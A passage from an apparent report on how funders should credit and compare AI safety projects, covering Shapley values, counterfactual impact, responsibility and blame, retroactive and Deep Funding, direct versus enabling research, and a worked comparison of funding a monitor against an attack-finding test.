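| 2 | 75% | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 7 | 6 | 1 |

If all three try, each has a Shapley value of about 0.33 after costs. That is better than nothing, so all three go ahead, which reduces the net benefit from 2 to 1. The third group's counterfactual impact is −1, so it would correctly stay out if it used that measure instead. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, replied that a positive Shapley value only shows that an attempt is better than doing nothing, and that groups should compare it with their other options. But these groups have no other options, and one too many still tries if they follow Shapley values.

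Manheim worried about the opposite error. He began with the three Western COVID-19 vaccines of late 2020. Each seems to have had little counterfactual value because the other two existed. Suppose three teams each have a 50% chance of making a vaccine, and a vaccine is worth three times the cost of one team's attempt. A team that knows the others will try has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed, so its attempt is worth 0.375 times its cost and it should drop out. If all three teams reason this way, nobody tries, although a single attempt would have been worth 1.5 times its cost.

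The mistake is to keep using the 12.5% after assuming that the other teams might drop out. Shapley values don't correct it, because each team's share of the expected benefit is 87.5% × 3 ÷ 3, or 0.875 times its cost, so all three would still drop out. They need to agree on which team should go ahead. During the discussion, Manheim accepted that Shapley values were the wrong tool for such choices and edited his post.

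Manheim still has a point about how funders respond to one another. The philosopher Toby Ord had suggested using Shapley values only while other people's decisions are still "live", meaning that they haven't yet committed themselves. Manheim answered that large funders almost never move last, because the others will respond next year. If a government cuts its own testing budget whenever a foundation pays for T's work, a proper estimate of the counterfactual should subtract the lost testing from T's benefit. For decisions, an assessor should use counterfactual impact, include other people's responses, and evaluate projects as a package if the same decision determines whether all of them go ahead.

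### Who counts as a contributor

A Shapley value depends on the list of contributors. In Sempere's vaccination example, a government vaccinates 3 million people and a charity's reminders add another 500,000. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets credit for about 45,000. The charity's cost per credited vaccination rises from $0.40 to $2.20, although the government and the charity do the same work in both cases.

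The same thing happens to T. Suppose four people wrote the method, and it would have been useless if any one of them had been missing. If we list the four as separate contributors alongside A and B, each gets 0.058 points, for a team total of 0.232, compared with 0.146 if we list T as a single contributor. The more indispensable members we list, the closer the team's total comes to 0.288, its full counterfactual impact. A team that wants more credit therefore has a reason to present itself as several necessary teams.

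Some lists of contributors also include people who did no work. Suppose an organisation has one vacancy and three equally good applicants with nothing else to do, and the work is worth 100 units whoever does it. The organisation's Shapley value is 75, and each applicant's is 8.33. The two rejected applicants get credit because either could have done the job. This division of credit makes some sense as a description of bargaining power, but it would be a strange way to award a prize.

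Whoever lists the contributors must also decide which of them count as tools. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* compares paying a person to deliver life-saving medicine with paying a robot to do it. If only people can receive credit, the donor's share doubles when the robot delivers the medicine. The same question will arise when AI agents do part of the research, and a funder should settle it before comparing a team that uses agents with one that employs human assistants.

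An evaluator can often agree with the people involved on who contributed to an ordinary indirect effect, but a diffuse effect has no obvious list of contributors. Suppose an essay changes how a field thinks about a hazard, and this eventually lowers the risk by 1 point. If the evaluator lists the essay, two laboratories and a funder, all of them necessary, the essay gets 0.25 points. If the evaluator adds sixteen others who were just as necessary, such as the editor who asked for a clearer argument and the lecturer who assigned the essay to students, it gets 0.05. Both figures follow the formula correctly. They differ because of where the evaluator stopped listing people, so any such figure is meaningless without the list.

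### Degrees of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern propose another way to compare contributors when an outcome either happens or doesn't. They define a contributor's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for that contributor to be decisive. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for the winner was decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have had to switch before one vote could matter, so k is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6.

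| Case | Would the outcome change without this one contributor? | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A winning voter, 6–5 | Yes | 1 | 1/6 |
| A winning voter, 11–0 | No | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| One of three necessary teams | Yes | 1 | 1/3 |
| One of two teams, either of which is enough | No | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One of four engineers whose separate repairs would each prevent an accident | No | 1/4 | 1/4 |

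Degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1. The six winning voters in the close election have a total of 6, so the measure can't be used to divide a prize. But a funder can use it to see how fragile an arrangement is. Chockler and Halpern note that a system tolerates faults only if none of its components has a high degree of responsibility for the result. If one small organisation has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the only test that a company runs before releasing a model, the company loses the test if the organisation closes. A second organisation that could do the same test would have no counterfactual impact in a normal year, but a funder might reasonably pay for it as insurance.

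The measure also applies to harm. Sempere imagines ten people who each copy and release a dangerous AI model, when one release is enough to do all the damage. Each can truthfully say the damage would have happened anyway. Each person's degree of responsibility is 1/10, and the Shapley value also assigns each of them a tenth of the damage.

Chockler and Halpern define blame as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thought every rifle was equally likely to be the loaded one, they all have a degree of blame of 1/10. A team that published a list of attacks after careful checks might be responsible for a later disaster without deserving much blame for it.

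Halpern later combined blame with shares that add up. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), he and Meir Friedenberg work out how much blame a group deserves, then divide it using rules like Shapley's. In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021), Baier, Funke and Majumdar also consider what people knew and when. In one of their examples, four bystanders reach an accident one after another, and three victims each need a helper. The first and third bystanders help, the second doesn't, and the fourth can see that one victim is still waiting. Before anyone acted, each bystander had a quarter of the responsibility. If the fourth walks away, she has all of it, because only she knew that her choice would decide whether the last victim got help, while the second could still hope that others would help.

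### Certificates and retroactive funding

A funder that pays for results needs shares that fit its budget. If it paid $1 million for each percentage point of counterfactual impact, it would owe T, A and B a total of $1.34 million for a reduction it values at $1.076 million. Paying this way would also encourage teams to divide their work into as many necessary pieces as possible, since they could claim the whole benefit for each piece. Shapley values, or a rough estimate of them, are a better basis for rewards, provided the funder fixes the list of contributors so that teams can't split themselves up afterwards.

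An impact certificate lets whoever did a piece of work sell all or part of the credit for it. In theory, an investor could pay for promising work early and sell the certificate to a philanthropist once the work had proved useful. In 2015 Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace offered to buy certificates for finished projects. They bought partial certificates for several projects for small sums, but no lasting resale market followed. A certificate is worth money only if people expect someone to want it later, and most philanthropists would rather pay for new work.

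Retroactive funding pays for useful work after it is finished, with or without certificates. Its supporters argue that people agree more easily on what has been useful than on what will be. Optimism, a network built on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave $1 million to 58 projects in its first round of retroactive funding in 2021, and 30 million of its tokens to 501 projects in its third, which ended in early 2024. Voters in the third round had to judge hundreds of applications. In the fourth, they chose between measures of how much projects were used, and a formula divided the money. This made the voters' work manageable, but projects whose benefits didn't show up in the measures would have lost out.

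Retroactive payment has a more serious problem when it is used for research on existential risk. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 points and a 50% chance of raising it by 0.2. On average it does harm, yet its backers collect a reward if it goes well and usually pay nothing if it goes badly. A funder can reduce this problem by paying for what a project could reasonably have been expected to achieve when it began, and by refusing to reward dangerous work that happened to turn out well. The funder must then work out what people knew at the time, which removes some of the advantage of judging afterwards.

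### Deep Funding

Deep Funding divides money between open-source software projects and the code they depend on. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, sponsored the first round with $250,000. According to Gitcoin, which supports funding for shared software, $170,000 of this was for the projects and the rest was for prizes to people who built AI models to help divide the projects' share.

*Deep Funding* (Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta) describes the system as a network in which every link has a weight between 0 and 1. If the link from project X to project Y has a weight of 0.2, Y deserves 20% of the credit for X. Each project also has an originality score, which is the share of credit it keeps for its own work. The web browser Brave might score 0.2 because its developers built it from another browser, Chromium, while the programming language Solidity might score 0.8. Of every $100 that reached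 Brave, $80 would then go to the projects it depends on.

A funder could treat research the same way. If a detector of dangerous behaviour had an originality score of 0.6, and T's method deserved half of the remaining credit, T would receive $20,000 of a $100,000 prize for the detector. T wouldn't have to apply for the money or even know that the detector existed.

According to Gitcoin, the first round's network had more than 40,000 links, too many for people to judge one by one. So jurors compared a small sample of projects, and competing AI models estimated all the weights. The organisers then used the models that came closest to the jurors' answers. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* reports that expert jurors made about 700 comparisons between 45 projects in a trial in late 2025. Yeung and colleagues have since moved towards a prediction market, in which traders bet on the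 weight a jury would give each project. They planned to distribute $350,000 in a round with more projects.

In an analysis of 611 comparisons by 51 jurors, the jurors agreed 89% of the time when the projects were very different but only 63% of the time when they were similar. Jurors who thought for longer didn't make better decisions. This suggests juries can separate major contributions from minor ones, but a small difference in credit between two similar benchmarks would mean little. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, by the organiser who collected the judgements for a later round, describes problems with the jurors' incentives and an AI-based model he built to help them vote. If AI tools help the jurors decide and other AI tools predict their decisions, close agreement between the decisions and the predictions is weaker evidence that either is right.

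Even listing the dependencies was hard. Yeung and colleagues report that some software maintainers complained about missing dependencies and others about irrelevant ones. Software is an easy case because a program usually comes with a machine-readable list of the code it needs. A research paper has only its references, which are much less reliable.

The weights also have no independent check. Yeung and colleagues say that nobody can measure a project's true weight in practice, and they expect jurors' estimates to vary a lot and perhaps be biased. The market predicts what jurors would say, so it can extend their judgement to thousands of links but can't show that the judgement is correct. A jury might give a large weight to a library that every project uses, even if programmers could replace it in a week. So the system is a promising way to share out a fixed prize, but its weights shouldn't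 decide which project gets the next grant.

### What to claim in public

In its annual report, T can honestly write that its method lowered the expected risk by an estimated 0.288 points, if it adds that this depended on the safeguards that A and B built and that the three teams' figures can't be added together. A funder that supported all three should report the joint reduction of 1.076 points once, along with the cost of all three projects. It would be false for the funder to write that it "helped to achieve" 1.340 points, even if it had estimated each part carefully.

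Shares are better when readers will add up or compare claims from many organisations, but only if every organisation uses the same method. Sempere considers a life that four contributors save together, each spending $5,000, when all four are necessary. Each can claim to save a life for $5,000 if they measure counterfactual impact. Shapley values credit each with a quarter of a life for $5,000, or one life for $20,000, which is the total the four spent. If only one of these contributors switched to Shapley values, it would look four times as expensive as before, and donors might move their money to a less effective organisation that hadn't switched. A funder can avoid this by asking every applicant for both figures and a list of the contributors included in the calculation.

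## Choosing between direct work and work that helps others

Credit shares describe finished work, so they don't help a researcher decide whether to spend a free year building a safeguard or a tool for people who build safeguards. The tool is useful only if some people build safeguards, but if everyone does, nobody is left to make tools that would help them. The right mix depends on how much the tools help and how many people use them.

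### A simple model of a field

This model is an illustration with invented numbers. A field has N researchers. Of these, e do enabling work and the rest work directly on safeguards. A direct researcher without help produces one unit of output a year, and the enabling researchers multiply this by m(e), so the field's total output is

(N − e) × m(e)

When the first person in a field of N switches to enabling work, the field loses one unit of direct output. Total output rises only if (N − 1) × m(1) is greater than N, so this person must raise everyone else's output by more than 1/(N − 1). That is about 1% in a field of 100, or 24 minutes of each person's 40-hour week, and about 11% in a field of ten.

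Later enabling researchers usually help less than the first. The table uses N = 100 and m(e) = 1 + 0.2√e.

| Enabling researchers | Direct researchers | Output of each direct researcher | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 1 | 99 | 1.20 | 119 |
| 10 | 90 | 1.63 | 147 |
| 19 | 81 | 1.87 | 152 |
| 30 | 70 | 2.10 | 147 |
| 50 | 50 | 2.41 | 121 |

The best number of enabling researchers is about 19. With 19, they add an average of 2.7 units each, but the nineteenth adds almost nothing. Any number from 10 to 30 gives a total within about 3% of the maximum, so a funder doesn't need to find the best number exactly.

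The model assumes that every direct researcher uses the tools. If only half do, the best number of enabling researchers falls to 11 and the total to 119. The model also treats people as interchangeable, but someone who produces three times the average has to raise other people's output by about 3% to justify switching, and a brilliant theorist may write software that nobody can use.

Some enabling work, such as a course for people who want to run courses, only helps other enabling work. If all 100 researchers do enabling work, the model's total is zero.

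Finally, the model covers a single year, while a good tool can last much longer. If one person spends a year building a benchmark that 100 people then use for five years, it needs to raise their output by about 0.2% to make up for the year spent building it. If the field stops using the benchmark after a year, the required increase goes back up to 1%.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

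Researchers often choose between problems by comparing their importance, neglectedness and tractability. Hendrycks and Mazeika define importance as the amount of risk that substantial progress would remove, neglectedness as how little people have explored the problem, and tractability as how much progress extra resources would probably bring. They expect people to neglect problems that require unusual skills, concern rare events or don't seem respectable. They consider a problem more likely to be tractable if researchers are making progress on measurable benchmarks for it.

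The importance of enabling work depends on the problems its users are trying to solve, so a test for hidden goals can matter only as much as the safeguards it improves. The tractability of enabling work depends partly on whether people will adopt it, because a working tool that nobody uses doesn't help solve any problem. A successful benchmark also makes its users' problem more tractable.

Neglectedness needs the most care, because a crowded problem gains little from another direct researcher but gives a toolmaker more people to help. An assessor should therefore count the people building similar tools separately from the people who might use them. Enabling work looks best when there are many potential users and few toolmakers. For a problem that only three people study, direct work is usually the better choice.

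### Help from outside the field

Counting only the people who say they work on a problem leaves out those who help with it for other reasons. For example, biomedical researchers who never mention ageing have probably contributed much of the progress against it.

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) tried to estimate this kind of help for AI safety. It quotes a 2017 estimate that the dedicated field had fewer than 100 people worldwide, and finds 94 people who had posted on the AI Alignment Forum since late 2018, 37 of whom worked on AI safety full-time. It puts the number of academics working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000.

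Most of those academics were trying to make AI more capable, but some of their work also makes current systems safer, as does research aimed at current safety. Some of these safety improvements may carry over to much more advanced systems. The essay multiplies these shares together, then treats a unit of relevant academic work as 80% less effective than a unit of dedicated work.

Some invented inputs show how the calculation works. If 95% of academic AI research is about capabilities and 5% of that also helps current safety, and another 2% of academic AI research is directly about current safety, then 6.75% helps current safety. If 10% of this carries over to advanced systems, 0.675% of the research is relevant. With 90,000 academics, that is about 600 people, equivalent to 120 dedicated researchers after the 80% discount. If only 1% carries over, the academics are equivalent to 12 dedicated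 researchers.

The essay concludes that academia's contribution was at least of the same order as the dedicated field's, but warns readers not to trust its particular estimates. In the comments, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris thought the discount should be larger, because the core problems probably need people who are trying to solve them. He guessed that the dedicated field did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. If that field had 100 people, the outsiders were equivalent to about 43 more. Each of the 600 academics in the example would then be worth about 7% of a dedicated researcher, a discount of 93%. Shlegeris also pointed out that the essay lists nine academic contributions from two decades, then says that two recent pieces of dedicated work seem more significant.

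Other commenters questioned what the headcount meant:

- One wasn't sure whether researchers who don't know about the danger lose 10% of their usefulness or 98%. If the loss is close to 98%, persuading them to aim at the right problem could be extremely valuable.
- Another pointed out that outsiders may all work on the same part of the problem. This does little harm if the neglected part has a substitute. But if a safe system needs both alignment and robustness, a thousand people working on robustness don't make up for a lack of people working on alignment.
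- A commenter who was installing AI models in hospital radiology clinics said that companies had strong commercial reasons to make such models robust. He thought that more than 90% of research on explaining AI decisions, by contrast, had very little value for understanding how the models work inside.
- Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours noted that most problems get outside help, so this lowers AI safety's priority only if it gets more help than its rivals do.

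These objections reduce the estimate but don't bring it to zero. Even on Shlegeris's figures, outside help gave a field of 100 researchers the equivalent of 143. An assessor who includes outside help under neglectedness should also include it under tractability. Otherwise, the assessor will treat doubling the dedicated field as doubling the total effort, when it would only raise the total from 143 to 243.

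Enabling work is also more valuable because outsiders can use it. If a benchmark made each of 600 academics 21% as useful as a dedicated researcher, up from 20%, the gain would equal adding six dedicated researchers.

The dedicated field is far larger than it was in 2020. The essay quotes 80,000 Hours' 2019 estimate that spending on AI safety was below $50 million a year. Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, another funder, Longview Philanthropy, expects to go from $60 million in 2025 to $350 million in 2026.

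But the money hasn't reached every part of the field. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a call for applicants from Coefficient Giving, says that perhaps most activities that would improve the outcome have no significant project devoted to them. Its examples include software to protect AI development from attackers and policy advice in countries the field has overlooked. A funder therefore has to judge how neglected each project is individually.

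### Whether a field should spread its effort

Advocates of diversification say a funder shouldn't put everything into one approach, even if it has the highest expected value, because the field would have nothing left if that approach failed. They cite investors, who spread their money for this reason. In their view, individuals can specialise, but the field as a whole should work on many contributing factors at once, from technical safeguards to safety culture. Experts tend to have similar opinions about which area is most important, so they will all work on it unless the field deliberately spreads its efforts.

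The advocates believe this has already happened once. Early AI safety researchers concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, because it seemed more general. Most other machine-learning researchers were working on deep learning outside reinforcement learning. That work turned out to be at least as promising, but safety researchers were slow to join it.

A critic replied that the comparison with finance is a mistake. Investors accept a lower expected profit in return for less variance, because losing half their savings would hurt them more than an equal gain would help. Somebody who wants to make an existential catastrophe less likely has no such reason to avoid variance. For example, spending a whole budget on approach A might have a 40% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point, and spending it on approach B a 30% chance, with half the budget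 lowering the risk by half as much. If the risk is 10%, spending everything on A lowers it to 9.6% on average. An even split is less likely to achieve nothing, but it lowers the risk only to 9.65% on average.

The critic is right that variance alone is no reason to diversify. There are better reasons, and the critic probably agreed with diversifying because a field can learn from it.

One reason to fund both approaches is diminishing returns. If the benefit of each approach grows with the square root of its share of the budget, the best plan is to spend 64% on A and 36% on B. This lowers the risk by 0.5 points on average, compared with 0.4 for A alone. The advocates' claim that contributing factors multiply supports a similar conclusion, because progress on one factor would make progress on the others more valuable, as with the parts of a safeguard that must all work. But the advocates exaggerate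 when they say that concentrating on one factor amounts to setting the others to zero, since a company's safety culture, for example, doesn't disappear when it receives no grant.

Returns can also increase. The critic expected a second researcher in a new area to add more than the first, because research is hard to do alone. If alignment methods help only once they are fully mature, it may also be right to put everything into the approach most likely to reach maturity.

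Learning is another reason to diversify. Suppose A lowers the risk by 0.4 points for every year in which it gets the whole budget. With the same budget, B has a 30% chance of lowering it by 1 point a year and a 70% chance of having no effect, for an average of 0.3 points. Over five years, funding only A lowers the risk by 2 points. If the funder instead spends a tenth of the first year's budget on B, and this reveals whether B works, it can then put all its money into whichever is better, which raises the expected reduction to 2.71 points. But if only one year is left, the experiment lowers the expected reduction from 0.40 to 0.39 points, because the funder has no time to use the result.

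People's skills also differ. The critic was much more productive in interpretability than in anything else they had tried. Someone who can do either five units of interpretability research or one unit of theory should choose interpretability unless one unit of theory is worth more than five units of interpretability. A field whose members all follow this rule will be fairly diverse even if nobody plans it.

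### Two opposite biases

A funder that has to justify its grants will tend to favour results it can count. It can document that a company installed a safeguard, but the benefits of a good tool are scattered through other people's papers, so the tool gets too little money. But indirect benefits are also easy to invent and hard to check, so a funder that tries to correct this bias by being generous to indirect claims will reward the people who make the boldest ones.

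An assessor can correct both biases by moving every estimate towards the average for similar past projects, and further when the evidence is weaker. Suppose the average project is worth 1 unit. She has good evidence for her estimate that a direct project is worth 2, so she keeps 80% of the difference from the average and ends up with 1.8. Her estimate that an enabling project is worth 5 is based mostly on its applicants' word, so she keeps only 20% of the difference and again gets 1.8. She chooses these percentages by judgement, but can improve them by recording her estimates and comparing them with what users report two years later.

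When Asya joined Coefficient Giving in 2021, she split her time evenly between technical AI safety grants and capacity building. She moved to capacity building full-time partly because she thought that team was several times more effective, perhaps ten times. She still considers the work badly underrated, but says the opportunities in technical research now look significantly better than they did in 2021. Her opinion is useful because she has done both jobs, though she also has a reason to believe in the one she chose.

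### How funders are choosing

Funders usually define direct work differently from this report. They call almost any research or policy job direct, and contrast it with capacity building, which means recruiting people, training them and giving them somewhere to work. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, does direct work by the funders' definition, although its measurements lower risk only if other people act on them.

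Asya argues that many of the people now joining METR, Redwood Research or Anthropic's safety teams would do more good by founding a capacity-building organisation or becoming one of its first employees. When she asked Shlegeris, who works at Redwood, he didn't know how many of them had the ability to do this, but thought those who did should strongly consider it. He also thought MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, was at least competitive with Redwood as a way to increase the amount of safety research.

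Readers on LessWrong worried that such programmes also supply researchers to companies that are making AI more powerful. According to a commenter involved with MATS, eight of its alumni work in safety for every one who works on capabilities. At that ratio, these careers do harm overall only if one capabilities researcher does more damage than eight safety researchers prevent. Another commenter suggested that early efforts to build the field led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which would probably make those efforts harmful on balance. Asya replied that anyone who counts the companies must also count the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risks, and that without it the world would face the same dangers with less understanding. Nobody can test what would have happened without those early efforts, so the ratio for a current programme is more useful to a funder.

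Many people in the field now expect transformative AI (AI that drastically changes society) within a few years, which leaves less time to use a new tool or employ a new researcher. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that newcomers need time before they do useful direct work and new organisations need years to earn trust, so it will become harder to bring them in soon enough. One LessWrong commenter guessed that half the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability, and would already give less priority to recruiting beginners. Asya agreed that short timelines weaken the case for working with high-school students, but she has often seen people, including some university students, begin useful work within a year.

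A rough calculation shows how much time recruitment needs to be worthwhile. Suppose a researcher gives up a year of her own work to recruit and train five people as able as she is. Half of them would have joined the field anyway, and all of them start useful work one year after she begins. Her effort is worthwhile if the critical date is more than 1.4 years away. If AI systems overtake half of her recruits before they contribute anything, the threshold rises to 1.8 years. If she can recruit only one person, under the original assumptions, it is three years. An efficient training programme can therefore be worthwhile even on quite short timelines, but a slow or inefficient one cannot.

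Coefficient Giving has responded by trying to spend faster on both kinds of work. In 2025 Claire Zabel launched a team there to decide what it should do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. She had previously run its capacity-building team, according to her Coefficient Giving staff profile. The other AI teams still hedge across a range of possible arrival dates.

The funder's recent grants include:

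- $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will do alignment research
- more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research
- $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and supplies data that other people use
- an initial $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, which it approved 12 days after the first conversation

The funder's announcement doesn't divide the total between direct and enabling work. It gives two reasons for hurrying: transformative AI may come soon, and other donors may soon bring much more money into the field. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so the funder considers a grant today worth more than the same grant in two years.

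*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving, says that as the organization's timelines shortened, its staff also spent more effort identifying missing projects and searching for people to found them. This takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, so they closed an open call for proposals to make room for it. According to the post, a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and having one fewer grantmaker would usually delay that money by a year.

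A commenter doubted this because he could immediately name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that some organisations want money from other sources, some would use it in ways that help but fall below the funder's standard, and others are waiting for an investigation. So part of the shortage comes from the funder's own standard. For someone considering a job as a grantmaker, the value of the job depends on which projects would otherwise go without money, not on the size of the budget.

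Training programmes are also adding ways for people to do enabling work. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announces a new track for people who want to found organisations or build the field, and a move to three fellowships a year.

### Comparing two proposals

Founders Pledge, which also makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, lists counterfactual impact, possible harm, funding gaps, organisational strength and urgent opportunities among the things it considers. An assessor comparing two proposals can put similar concerns in an order that deals first with whatever might make the rest unnecessary:

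1. Does funding one proposal rule out the other? If the funder can afford both and both are good enough, it doesn't need to rank them.
2. Who will use the result, and what have they agreed to do?
3. How much will their work improve, and how much will that lower the risk?
4. Will the result arrive in time, and would somebody else have supplied it by then?
5. What harm could it do?
6. Which answer would reverse the ranking if it were wrong?
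7. What is the cheapest way to check that answer before making the grant?

Suppose a funder has $1 million and two proposals that each need all of it. One team wants to finish a monitor that one company would install without changes. Another wants to build a test that eight groups could use to find attacks their own monitors miss. Each working monitor would lower existential risk by 0.05 percentage points, and the test would raise each group's chance of producing a working monitor by 10 percentage points. All the numbers are invented, and the effects of different monitors add up.

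| Question | Monitor | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Will anyone use it? | 40% chance that it works and the company installs it | Each group has a 50% chance of using it, so four do on average |
| Reduction in risk for each user | 0.05 points | 10% of 0.05, or 0.005 points |
| Expected reduction | 0.020 points | 0.020 points |
| Chance that it arrives in time and nobody else supplies it first | 50% | 60% |
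| Reduction after this allowance | 0.010 points | 0.012 points |
| Expected harm, after a similar allowance | 0.001 points, from false reassurance | 0.004 points, from attackers and faster commercial progress |
| Net reduction | 0.009 points | 0.008 points |

The monitor's estimated value is slightly higher, but the ranking could easily change depending on how many groups use the test. The test is worth 0.014 points if six groups use it and 0.002 if only two do. The funder can call all eight groups and ask what they use now, what they would stop using, and whether they would assign an engineer to try a prototype.

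If two, four and six users are equally likely and the calls reveal the true number, the funder will choose the test when there are six and the monitor otherwise. This raises the expected reduction from 0.009 points to about 0.0107. At the monitor's rate of return, the increase is worth about $185,000, far more than a few days of calls would cost.

The calls would be pointless if the funder expected dangerous systems much sooner. Suppose the team can deliver the monitor within months, but the eight groups would need another year after the test's release to improve their designs. The monitor's figures stay the same, but the test's chance of making a difference in time falls from 60% to 40%. Even with six users, the test would be worth only 0.008 points, so the funder should pay for the monitor straight away.
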